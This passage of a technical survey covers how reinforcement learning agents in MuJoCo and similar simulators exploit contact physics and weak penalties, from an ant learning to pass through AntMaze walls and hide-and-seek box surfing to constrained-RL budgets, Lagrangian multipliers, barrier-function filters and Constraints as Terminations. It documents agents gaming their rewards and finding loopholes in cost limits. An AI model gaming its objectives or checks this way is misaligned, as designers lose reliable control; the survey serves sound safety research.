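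Speed affects the depth more. With the same default settings, a body that hits a wall at speed $v$ sinks about $0.02\,v/e$ into it before stopping, where $e \approx 2.72$. The table compares this depth with the distance the body covers in one time step of 0.01 seconds. The formula assumes that no other force pushes the body and that the time step is very short, so the depths are only a rough guide.

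| Speed | Distance per 0.01 s step | Depth before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 cm | 0.7 cm |
| 5 m/s | 5 cm | 3.7 cm |
| 10 m/s | 10 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 50 m/s | 50 cm | 37 cm |

A soft contact can also fail at low speed if the gap is nearly big enough for the object to fit. In *body with mesh geom fits through hole slightly smaller than it*, a discussion among MuJoCo users, a ball slipped through a funnel whose hole was slightly too small for it. Another user found that hardening the contact, by setting its time constant to 0.004 seconds, and switching on the noslip option together seemed to solve the problem. Noslip suppresses the sideways slipping that soft contacts permit, but MuJoCo's documentation warns that it can occasionally make a simulation unstable when many contacts interact.

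### Tunnelling

A body can also pass through a wall without the engine applying any force. *Contact and Collision*, from the manual of the biomechanics simulator ArtiSynth, explains that the collision check uses only the bodies' positions at a fixed moment and ignores their velocity. A fast or thin enough body can therefore be on one side of a wall at one check and on the other side at the next. Game developers call this tunnelling.

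At 50 m/s, the speed of the cartwheeling cheetahs, a body moves 0.5 m between checks if the time step is 0.01 seconds. Suppose that a ball 20 cm wide flies at a wall 10 cm thick. The two overlap for only 30 cm of the ball's path, so if the ball's position at the last check before the wall is random, the engine misses the collision two times out of five. In general, a body of width $w$ can skip a wall of thickness $W$ completely only if

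$$v\,h > w + W ,$$

where $h$ is the time step.

A body may pass through a wall even when the engine detects the overlap. ArtiSynth's manual warns that a body can sink so deep into an object that the engine registers contact with the wrong side. If the object is a wall, the force would then push the body out the far side instead of back the way it came.

MuJoCo also decides whether two bodies are in contact from the distance between them at the current step. In its documentation, CCD stands for convex collision detection, whereas in game engines it usually means continuous collision detection, which accounts for the body's movement between steps. Godot Engine's *Troubleshooting physics issues* recommends continuous detection as a first remedy for tunnelling and thicker collision shapes as another.

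Shorter time steps help too, but only up to a certain speed. In *may I ask you a question please*, an online discussion about a ball falling through the ground, a commenter calculates that the ball moves about 2.5 units per step at 30 steps per second and about 0.65 at 120. The shorter step should keep the ball from passing through the ground, but the commenter adds that it may still do so if it falls from higher up and nothing limits its speed. HalfCheetah has the same problem because its reward for speed is uncapped.

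In September 2026, MuJoCo added an experimental way of advancing time, called the discrete integrator, which keeps contacts stable however stiff they are and however long the time step. If a contact is too stiff for the time step, the engine by default replaces it with the stiffest spring the step can handle without making the body rebound. This should reduce violent reactions to deep overlaps, but it wouldn't prevent tunnelling, because the engine can't apply force at a contact it never detected.

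### The ant that went through the wall

AntMaze is a set of tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, must find its way through a maze to a goal. The walls are solid objects in MuJoCo, and the designers relied on them to keep the ant in the corridors. In 2025, abagaria, in *[Bug Report] Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, described an ant that could go through the walls.

The agent used a standard learning algorithm, TD3, with an extra reward for novelty. At first the ant rarely got through a wall, but the agent learned to do it more reliably as training continued.

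A novelty reward makes this kind of learning likely. One common version pays

$$\text{bonus}(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}} ,$$

where $n(s)$ is an estimate of how often the agent has visited states like $s$. A familiar stretch of corridor with 10,000 visits pays 0.01. A place the agent has never reached before pays 1 on the first visit, a hundred times as much. A single accidental crossing can therefore bring a burst of reward that strengthens whatever movements led to it. An agent trained only to reach the goal would have less reason to repeat the accident, unless the crossing brought it closer to the goal.

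The novelty bonus shrinks as the ant returns to the same place, so the bonus alone should eventually stop encouraging it to go through walls. But the maze is U-shaped, and a route through the wall between its two arms could be much shorter than the route round the bend. If the ant found that shortcut, the reward for reaching the goal could keep the ant using it after the bonus had shrunk. The bug report doesn't specify which walls the ant crossed.

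It also doesn't establish the cause. Its title attributes the problem to collision detection, but it gives no speeds or contact forces. Simple tunnelling looks unlikely, because the walls are thick. Farama Foundation's *ant maze* shows a maze as a grid of square cells, each either open or a wall, so the walls are as thick as the corridors are wide. Documentation for an earlier version of the task gives a physics step of 0.01 seconds. With that step, an ant would have to travel at more than 400 m/s to skip a wall 4 m thick.

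Such a speed is possible only if the simulation has already gone badly wrong, for example if a leg got stuck deep inside a wall and the engine pushed the ant out with enormous force. A contact force that points the wrong way could also move the ant through the wall gradually. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher could record the ant's position, speed and contact forces during a crossing, then repeat the same actions with a smaller time step. The issue was still open in June 2025.

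A designer can add a second safeguard without knowing the cause. The program already has a map of the maze, so it can check at every physics step whether the ant's torso is inside a wall cell. An ant moving at 10 m/s would take 40 steps of 0.01 seconds to cross a 4 m wall, so the check would have many chances to detect it. The program should then end the episode and withhold its novelty bonus. Otherwise, the agent could still collect a large bonus for the first unfamiliar state inside the wall.

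### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents are spheres that can push themselves horizontally, turn, and grab a nearby object or lock it in place.

On each step, the hiders earn 1 if the seekers can't see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, neither team earns a reward and the seekers can't act, so that the hiders have time to prepare. The teams improve by playing against each other, and when one finds a new strategy, the other has to learn to overcome it.

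The hiders first learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. After about 110 million episodes, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last new strategy. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter, which the researchers call box surfing. A shorter test could easily have ended before this behaviour appeared.

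Box surfing looks like a physics error, but the contacts can work exactly as intended. If a person stands on a box and tries to push it along, the box pushes back on the person equally hard, so the pair goes nowhere. The agents don't need anything to push against. Their movement action applies a horizontal force $F$ to their own bodies whether or not they are touching the ground, as if each had a small jet engine. When an agent of mass $m_a$ holds onto a box of mass $m_b$, and friction with the floor is small, both accelerate at

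$$a = \frac{F}{m_a + m_b} .$$

So a better contact model or a smaller time step would not stop box surfing. The designers would have to change the action, for example by letting agents push themselves only while they are touching the floor.

The researchers left the action unchanged, and the hiders learned to lock every box before building a shelter. Their reward continued to fall even after they learned this defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Teams of three locked 36 percent more boxes during preparation than a single hider did.

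Packt Hub, a technology news site, repeats OpenAI's list of other surprising behaviours. The hiders sometimes exploited faulty contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, the only behaviour on the list attributed to such a fault. Packt Hub doesn't explain how they did this. They may have pressed a ramp into an outer wall until the engine pushed it out on the far side.

The seekers also learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. This could be an ordinary jump, since a ramp can turn forward movement into upward movement. If no other force did any work, a seeker running at 5 m/s could rise by at most

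$$\frac{v^2}{2g} \approx 1.3 \text{ m} .$$

A much higher jump would mean the seeker had gained energy, either from continuing to push itself against the ramp or from an error in the contact force. The description gives no speeds or heights, so it is unclear whether the launch used faulty physics.

### The edge of the play area

In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it, using it as a shield. They did not need a physics error, because their reward did not depend on staying in the play area, a square 18 m wide. Baker and colleagues added a reward of −10 for agents that went too far outside it.

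The effect of this penalty depends on how often it applies. Getting out of sight raises a hider's reward from −1 to 1, a gain of 2 per step. If the penalty applies on every step outside, it always outweighs the gain from running away. If it applied only once, a hider that would otherwise have been seen would recover the loss after five steps.

The main game penalises agents for leaving the play area but not for pushing objects out of it, so hiders could shove a ramp out and avoid the penalty by staying inside. A simpler version with fixed rooms also penalises agents that take an object outside. That rule is closer to what the designers wanted, but Baker and colleagues don't test whether it would have stopped hiders from removing ramps in the main game.

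In another variant of the game, agents worked around a penalty on their own position. Seekers try to collect food from the middle of an arena, and hiders try to protect it. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with long boxes. The seekers couldn't act during this phase, but they weren't fixed in place, so the hiders could move them by ordinary contact. The designers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

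In that version, hiders received a penalty for getting close to the arena walls after the preparation phase. When the researchers applied the penalty throughout the episode, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. They took about twice as long to learn this.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were very good at exploiting small inaccuracies, including those in the simulated physics. They don't report how often each exploit occurred, so the evidence shows that the agents could find these behaviours, but not whether faulty contacts or permitted moves caused more trouble.

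### Learning to Run

Even when joint stops work properly, an agent may lean on them in a way that would risk injury in a real runner. *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty et al., 2018) describes a 2017 competition that tried to discourage leaning on the stops with a penalty.

The competition's 442 teams had to make a two-dimensional model of the human body run as far as possible in ten seconds. The model had to cross soft balls fixed to the ground, and sometimes one of its hip muscles was weakened. The teams used OpenSim, a simulator for biomechanics research. Every 0.01 seconds, the agent chose how strongly to excite each of 18 leg muscles. The muscles responded with a delay, and the force they produced depended on their length and contraction speed.

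The model's ligaments acted as its joint stops. They were springs at the hip, knee and ankle that engaged only when a joint bent or straightened a long way, and they grew stiffer as it went further. As with MuJoCo's soft joint limits, the agent could push into them against a growing opposing force. It could use this force to hold up part of the body without muscle effort.

The score after $T$ seconds was

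$$\text{score} = p_T - \lambda \int_0^T F_{\text{lig}}(t)\, dt .$$

Here $p_T$ is how far the pelvis has travelled from the start, in metres, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The combined ligament force $F_{\text{lig}}$ is the square root of the sum of the squared forces in each ligament. The run ended early if the pelvis fell below 0.65 m.

The organisers set $\lambda$ to $10^{-7}$, which was far too low, and they attribute this to an initial mistake in the system. The strongest muscle in the model can produce 9,594 newtons when its length is fixed. If $F_{\text{lig}}$ had stayed at that level for all ten seconds, the penalty would have been

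$$10^{-7} \times 9{,}594 \times 10 \approx 0.01 \text{ m} .$$

The runner would have lost about a centimetre. The penalty weight would have to be about a hundred times larger to deduct one metre for the same load. The penalty measured the right thing, but it was so small that a runner could gain by loading its ligaments heavily for even a tiny increase in speed.

The best submission scored 45.97, an average of about 4.6 m/s from the start of the run, while the organisers' baseline scored 20.08. In the final round, the organisers tested each agent ten times in environments the teams hadn't seen, and the top three agents' scores varied little enough to make their ranking clear.

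The testing procedure also made some simulator exploits less useful. Some teams had reduced OpenSim's accuracy to speed up training, but the organisers ran the official simulation themselves and accepted only muscle commands from the agents. A gait that depended on the less accurate physics would probably have done badly in the test. The procedure wouldn't have stopped agents from exploiting an error in the official simulator.

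To see how natural the gaits were, Kidziński and colleagues ran the submitted agents on flat ground at full muscle strength and compared their joint angles with those of 20 people running at 4 m/s. The simulated hips bent and straightened further than human hips. The knees were too bent when the foot landed, and they bent most about 80 percent of the way through each stride, compared with 65 percent in people. The pelvis rule allowed this because a runner with bent knees can easily keep its pelvis above 0.65 m.

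The weak ligament penalty may not be the main reason for these differences. The organisers suggest that the hips moved too far because the model was confined to two dimensions. A person can swing a leg slightly outwards to clear the ground, but the model had to bend its hip more. The best agents also ran somewhat faster than the people in the comparison. Kidziński and colleagues compared joint angles rather than ligament forces, so their results don't show how much the agents relied on those forces to stop their joints.

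The teams' choices also affected the gaits. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) describes eight of the top entries. Many of the teams shaped the reward during training, so an agent could learn from a different reward than the one that determined its place in the competition. Others simplified the task by holding each action for several steps or restricting the muscle commands to a few values.

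For future work, the organisers proposed rewarding runners for saving energy. *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023) similarly penalises muscle effort, adjusting the penalty's weight during training according to how well the agent performs. The weight therefore doesn't have to be fixed in advance, as it was in Learning to Run. The method produced robust, close to human walking, even in MyoLeg, a complex three-dimensional leg model. But when the same model ran at full speed, its torso swung strongly from side to side. The paper suggests adding arms to the model or rewarding it for keeping its head steady.

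## Safety Gym: cost budgets and action filters

The organisers of Learning to Run had to choose the weight of their ligament penalty in advance, and they set it far too low. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer instead sets how much violation to allow, and the training algorithm looks for a penalty weight that keeps the agent within that limit.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues that safety requirements belong in constraints of this kind and not in the reward. Nobody can tell before training which penalty weight will produce the level of safety they want. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed weight also doesn't ensure that the agent stays safe during training.

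### A penalty that adjusts itself

Let $J_C(\pi)$ be the average total cost of an episode, which has to stay within the budget $d$. The Lagrangian method rewrites the constrained problem as

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ acts as the price of one unit of cost. At any given moment, the agent trains on $r - \lambda c$, which is an ordinary reward with a penalty. The difference is that the algorithm keeps changing the price. Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, use the update

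$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d),\; 0\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose $d = 25$, $\eta = 0.01$ and the agent's average cost is 60. Each update then adds 0.35 to the multiplier. If the cost drops to 20, each update subtracts only 0.05, so it takes 70 updates to reverse ten of the earlier ones. An agent that badly overshoots the limit early in training can therefore face an excessive penalty long afterwards.

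The multiplier also tends to swing around its target value. If breaking the limit for one step gains the agent 2 in reward, doing so raises its penalized reward whenever $\lambda$ is below 2 and lowers it whenever $\lambda$ is above 2. A small change in $\lambda$ can thus switch the agent from frequent violations to none.

Some implementations cap the multiplier. *RECREG* (2026), for example, tests a standard Lagrangian algorithm with a learning rate of 0.01 and a maximum multiplier of 100. With a cap, the constraint can become a fixed penalty again, and an agent that gains more than 100 in reward per unit of cost would still have a net gain.

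### What the first benchmark found

OpenAI's Safety Gym is a set of MuJoCo tasks for comparing constrained reinforcement learning algorithms. A robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target in a cluttered area whose layout changes every episode. The robot can be Point, which turns and drives; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which walks on four legs.

On the way, the robot should keep out of hazard zones and avoid fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. A hazard zone is a circle on the ground that the robot can drive through unhindered, so only the cost gives the agent a reason to go around it.

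Each step on which the robot breaks a rule adds 1 to the episode's cost, however many rules it breaks. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25, which allows violations on 2.5 percent of steps. They trained five algorithms on 18 tasks, with three random seeds each. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ignore the cost, and the table gives the averages relative to PPO.

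| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian versions nearly met the limit but lost most of the return. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) computes a new penalty at each update from a local approximation of the problem. It kept more of the return but stayed well over the limit on most tasks. Ray and colleagues attribute the excess to approximation errors.

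Low cost alone doesn't show that an agent has learned to do the task safely. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the cost limit, but its return rounded to 0.00. A robot that stood still would also have low cost and no return, provided it started in a safe place and nothing ran into it. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with Doggo, so the body was not too hard to control.

Training also involves many violations, even when the algorithm works. A Point agent trains for 10 million steps, and a run that averaged 25 violations per episode would include 250,000 of them. The release post, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), mentions the ideal of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues concede that standard algorithms that learn without a model or a store of past experience can't get close to this, because they learn to avoid violations by committing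 them.

### Speed limits for Hopper and HalfCheetah

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, applies cost budgets to the walking bodies from earlier sections. It adds tasks in which Hopper, HalfCheetah and other bodies earn more reward for moving faster but should stay below a speed limit.

Their paper describes the cost as the speed itself, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes it as 1 for each step over a threshold. The results fit the second description, since an unconstrained agent's average cost comes close to 1,000 per episode on several bodies but never exceeds it.

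Safety-Gymnasium also constrains joint angles in a task with two robot hands. One forefinger joint can normally swing 20 degrees either way, but the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step the joint is more than 10 degrees from the centre. The designer can therefore penalise angles outside a narrower range without changing the simulated joint.

On Hopper, all the constrained algorithms kept their average cost under 25. The table shows six of the nine algorithms tested, with costs converted into steps per episode.

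| Algorithm | Return relative to PPO | Steps over the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 550 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.58 | 22 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.59 | 18 |
| CPO | 0.73 | 12 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.73 | 11 |
| CUP | 0.73 | 5 |

The agents that used the least of their budget did at least as well as the others. On Humanoid, CPPO-PID had the highest return of any constrained algorithm and an average cost of 0.00. A budget of 25 therefore doesn't seem to raise returns much on these tasks, and a designer could allow far fewer violations without losing much speed.

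CPPO-PID is a Lagrangian method with a steadier multiplier. The ordinary update overshoots because it only accumulates past violations. A PID controller adds a term for the current violation and another for how fast it is changing, so the penalty can start to decrease as soon as the cost begins to fall. Ji and colleagues found that this reduced the share of training the agent spent far over the limit.

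The paper also reports that every constrained algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on the speed tasks, but this is true only of the average over all six bodies. On Humanoid alone, TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the speed limit for about 60 steps per episode.

The 20 navigation tasks were harder. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on 6 of them and CPO on 12. PPO-Lagrangian also ranked above CPO in the original Safety Gym, although here CPO met the limit on all six speed tasks.

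### More recent results

In *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit for long periods, whereas Ray and colleagues had found them more or less reliable. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and *SteinGate* describes the multiplier as sensitive to its settings. The paper also proposes a competing method, so its developers had less reason to tune the older ones carefully.

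Another approach, Sauté, adds the agent's remaining cost budget to its observation. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built for fast simulation, a PPO version of Sauté kept its cost under 25 in only a quarter of the tests, compared with about an eighth for unconstrained PPO.

*SGPC* (2026) reports better results from steering the policy towards actions that the algorithm predicts are safe. Once training had settled, its agents generally stayed below the cost limit of 25, and their costs fluctuated less than with Lagrangian methods. All of these results are about average costs, though, so they don't show how violations are spread within an episode or between episodes.

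### What an average allows

Suppose a designer gives Hopper a cost of 1 for each step its torso is below 0.7 m, with a limit of 25 per episode. The designer first has to switch off the usual termination rule, because otherwise the episode would end on the first such step and the cost could never exceed 1.

As with ANYmal's torso range, the average can hide a long violation. A hopper that dips below 0.7 m for 25 steps in every episode meets the limit, but so does one that stays up in nine episodes out of ten and lies down for 250 steps in the tenth. The Lagrangian method treats both the same because the multiplier depends only on the average. If lying down for two seconds would damage the robot, the budget doesn't protect against it.

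The same problem arises with other quantities, such as torque. Hu and colleagues limit the average torque on Hopper and four other bodies to 0.4 of the maximum. An agent could meet this limit by using full torque on 40 percent of steps and none on the rest, which would do little to protect a motor from overload.

Discounting can loosen the limit further. The formal definition in Safety-Gymnasium discounts future costs, just as the return discounts future rewards. A body that pays a cost of $\bar c$ on every step then has a total of $\bar c/(1-\gamma)$, so a limit of $d$ allows

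$$\bar c = d\,(1 - \gamma) .$$

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses this formula to turn the benchmark's budget into a limit per step. With $d = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 0.25, which allows 250 bad steps in an episode of 1,000. An undiscounted budget of 25 would allow only 25 bad steps, so a designer who reuses that number as a discounted budget makes the limit ten times looser.

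### Limits that hold at every step

A designer can rule out occasional disasters by limiting the worst episodes instead of the average. Ray and colleagues mention two such limits. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount. If no more than 5 percent of episodes may have a cost above 25, the policy that lies down in one episode out of ten violates the constraint. A limit on conditional value at risk applies to the average cost of the worst episodes, which for the same policy is 250 over the worst tenth. Neither rule stops the hopper that dips for 25 steps in every episode.

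The designer can exclude both policies by setting $d = 0$. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means violations have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) runs ten existing algorithms with this limit and reports a safety probability alongside the reward. The limit is difficult for Lagrangian methods because $J_C - d$ can never be negative. The multiplier can therefore rise but never fall, so one chance violation makes the agent permanently more cautious.

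A limit of zero violations also has to be achievable. The hopper in the DeepMind Control Suite starts each episode in a random configuration, and in some episodes its torso is presumably too low from the start, so no policy can avoid that first violation. The designer would have to change the starting states or begin counting violations only after the hopper has had time to get up.

Some alternatives don't require perfect compliance from the start of training. Graded termination, for example, penalises each violation according to its size. Another option gives every state its own multiplier, so the penalty can be high where the agent tends to break the limit and low elsewhere.

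### A constraint in place of a fixed effort penalty

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) applies multipliers of this kind to a different problem, bang-bang control, in which an agent switches rapidly between full torque in opposite directions. Agents often do this because it can work well in simulation, but it wears out a real machine. The usual remedy is a penalty on effort, whose weight the designer has to guess.

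Bohez and colleagues reversed the roles of reward and cost. Their agent minimises effort as long as it does the task well enough:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[Q_c(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_a\,[Q_r(s,a)] \ge \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} \ \text{ in every state } s .$$

Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the expected discounted reward and effort after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar r$ is the required reward per step. A neural network learns a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state along with these estimates. Early in training, the multiplier puts nearly all the weight on the task. Once the agent meets the requirement, the weight shifts towards saving effort.

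They tested a simpler version on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with the single requirement that the average reward per step be at least 0.9 out of 1. On the humanoid standing task, the agent earned about the same reward as one trained with the suite's own effort term, but its effort penalty was 80 percent lower. The suite's effort term has only a small effect on the reward, so an agent trained with it gains little by reducing effort further once the humanoid is standing.

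The trade-off was less favorable for walking. The effort penalty fell from 29.6 to 21.6, but the average reward also fell, from 0.96 to 0.87, because the agent could save effort by walking more slowly. In the second half of the episode, when the humanoid was already on its feet, the reward was 0.90, almost exactly at the limit.

Another experiment simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot, on rough ground. With a single multiplier and a target of 0.5 m/s, the agent alternated during training between walking too slowly and too fast. Using a separate multiplier for each state kept it closer to the target. The final agent exceeded the target by 0.05 m/s, with a power penalty of 143 watts. The agent trained with the best fixed weight exceeded it by 0.13 m/s, with a penalty of 251 watts, even though its reward stopped rising at the target speed. At a target of 0.1 m/s, however, the agent trained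 with a fixed weight used less power than the one trained with an adjustable penalty.

Bohez and colleagues describe these constraints as holding at each step, but the formula sets a minimum for the expected discounted future reward from each state, not for the reward at that step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\bar r = 0.9$, the agent needs an expected discounted total of 90. It could earn nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step forever, for a total of about 90.4. A brief stop may be acceptable for a walking robot, but a torso limit that allowed ten time steps on the ground would not be a state-wise limit.

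The method works on real hardware. A robot arm learned to bring a cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95 percent of the time. In a 600-step episode, this still allows up to 30 steps out of sight.

### Correcting each action

An action filter corrects each action before it reaches the body. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues checks only one step ahead, which can be too late to stop a body that is falling fast. A better filter also limits how quickly the body may approach the boundary.

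A control barrier function gives the filter such a rule. It is a function that is positive inside the permitted range and zero at the boundary, and the filter allows it to shrink only gradually. Let $z$ be the height of Hopper's torso and define $h = z - 0.7$. One possible rule is

$$h_{t+1} \ge 0.9\, h_t .$$

At a height of 0.9 m, the torso has a margin of 0.2 m. The rule lets that margin shrink to 0.18 m on the next step, so the torso may fall to 0.88 m. From 0.71 m, it may fall by only 1 mm. Since Hopper's steps last 0.008 seconds, these drops correspond to downward speeds of 2.5 m/s and 0.125 m/s. After $n$ steps, a starting margin of $h_0$ is still at least $0.9^n h_0$, so it never reaches zero.

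The guarantee depends on the filter always finding an action that satisfies the rule, and there may be none while Hopper is in mid-air. Its motors push its body parts against each other, so they can't slow the fall of its centre of mass. Stretching the leg downwards can raise the torso a little relative to the rest of the body, but only until the leg is straight.

If the whole body falls from rest with the torso at 1.25 m and the foot tucked up, the torso reaches 0.91 m at a speed of about 2.6 m/s. From then on, it falls faster than the rule allows. No torque can prevent the violation unless the foot reaches the ground in time.

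The filter therefore has to act earlier, by preventing the jump or ensuring that the leg is ready to land. This requires a barrier function that depends on speed and leg position as well as height. Its positive region should contain only states from which the body can still recover, like the smaller safe set that Oh and colleagues use. Finding that region is much harder than writing down $z - 0.7$.

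The filter also depends on its model of the body. If the true margin can be smaller than the predicted one by up to $\varepsilon$, the rule guarantees only

$$h_{t+1} \ge 0.9\, h_t - \varepsilon .$$

Repeated errors in the same direction could bring the margin down to $-10\varepsilon$, so an error of 1 mm per step could leave the torso 1 cm below the limit. Requiring an extra $\varepsilon$ of margin on each step removes the problem, but only if the designer knows how large the error can be. For a walking robot, the error can change abruptly when a foot touches the ground or slips.

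*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most filters based on finding states from which failure can still be avoided cannot handle the walking body it uses, with its sudden contacts. Its own method learns a model of the body and uses it to tell which actions leave failure avoidable. On this walker and a pole-balancing cart, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods, with equal or better control. Some failures remained, as expected of a filter that has to learn its model from experience.

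A filter that selects the nearest permitted action also depends on the units used to measure distance between actions. In Hopper, changing the torque command by 0.5 at the hip counts the same as changing it by 0.5 at the ankle, though the effects on the body can be different. Ray and colleagues warn that filters can be sensitive to this and suggest scaling actions so that equal distances correspond to equal amounts of energy.

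### Learning the limit from demonstrations

Budgets and filters both rely on the designer to say which states are bad. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the alignment problem (getting an agent to do what its users intend) from the reward to the cost function. They reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human data, just as it can learn rewards. They also expect a rule such as not hitting people to transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

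*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) tested both ideas. Its algorithm is given the reward function and demonstrations from an expert who obeys an unknown constraint. If the expert passes up reward that an unconstrained agent would collect, the constraint may be the reason.

The algorithm trains a network $\zeta(s,a)$ to be near 1 where an action is permitted and near 0 where it is forbidden. It alternates between two steps. First, it trains an agent to maximise the reward without doing what the network currently forbids. Then it changes the network in the direction

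$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta\big],$$

which raises $\zeta$ where the expert goes and lowers it where only the agent goes. An additional term encourages the network to forbid as little as possible.

In a small grid world, the agent was meant to drive round a track and collect rewards on certain tiles. An agent trained only on the reward stepped back and forth on one tile, while an agent also trained with the learned constraint matched the expert's performance. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the agents could earn reward more easily by moving backwards, but a hidden rule forbade going more than 3 units behind the start. The learned constraint brought both agents up to the expert's level, as did a modified version of GAIL, an imitation method that learns to recognise expert behaviour.

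The two methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraint from Ant to other bodies. Agents using the new method reached expert performance with a simple point robot and with an ant that had two disabled legs. Agents using the GAIL version broke no rules but earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint, which suggests that the GAIL constraint forbade too much. The hidden rule depended only on position, which has the same meaning for every body. A limit on torso height would be harder to transfer, because a height that is safe for one body may mean that another has fallen.

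A similar method might stop HalfCheetah from cartwheeling if the expert always ran upright, since only the agent would visit upside-down states. But the network could also forbid a good upright gait that the expert never used. The demonstrations can't show whether the expert avoided a movement because it was forbidden or because they didn't think of it. The algorithm assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and it needs a simulator in which the agent can break the rules while learning them.

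Demonstrations are hard to collect for complicated bodies. For *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), people used a keyboard to steer Point and Car through four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but nobody could easily control a humanoid's joints that way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* instead infers constraints from preferences between behaviours, and its test bodies include Humanoid. A person can judge which of two attempts is safer without being able to make a humanoid walk.

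## Constraints as Terminations: graded penalties on legged robots

*Constraints as Terminations* (CaT, 2024), by Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, turns every violation into a probability of losing all future reward, which rises with the size of the violation. The method falls between Hopper's health check, which ends the episode at the first violation, however small, and a cost budget, which the agent can choose when to use up. They tested it on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints.

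### From a violation to a probability

Each constraint has a function $c_i(s,a)$ that is positive when the robot breaks the limit, so it has the opposite sign from the margin $g$ used earlier. For a maximum torso height, it would be $c = h - h_{\max}$. The size of the violation is $c_i^+ = \max(0, c_i)$.

A robot may have limits in metres, newtons and radians, so the algorithm needs a common scale. It divides each violation by a running maximum, which it updates after every batch of experience:

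$$c_i^{\max} \leftarrow \tau\, c_i^{\max} + (1-\tau) \max_{\text{batch}} c_i^+ .$$

The decay rate $\tau$, between 0 and 1, makes the maximum follow new data gradually. The probability of termination is then

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\, \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right),$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and $p_i^{\max}$ is a cap that the designer sets for each constraint. Only the constraint with the largest result counts. The agent maximises

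$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \left(\prod_{t'=0}^{t} \gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\right) r_t\right],$$

so a violation reduces the weight on the current reward and on everything after it.

Despite the name, the simulated robot carries on after a violation. The program doesn't draw a random number to decide whether the reward stops, either, because multiplying by $1-\delta$ gives the same average. For an algorithm such as PPO, the change takes a few lines of code. The learning target goes from $r + \gamma \hat v(s')$ to

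$$(1-\delta)\,\big(r + \gamma \hat v(s')\big).$$

When $\delta = 1$, the target is 0, so the agent loses even the reward for the step on which it broke the limit. It would keep that reward under an ordinary termination.

The method assumes that rewards are never negative. Shrinking a negative reward would help the agent, so it could gain by breaking limits, just as a hopper with negative rewards gains by falling.

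### What a 2 cm violation costs

Suppose a robot's torso is 2 cm outside its height limit, the running maximum is 8 cm and the cap is 0.25. Then

$$\delta = 0.25 \times \frac{2}{8} = 0.0625 .$$

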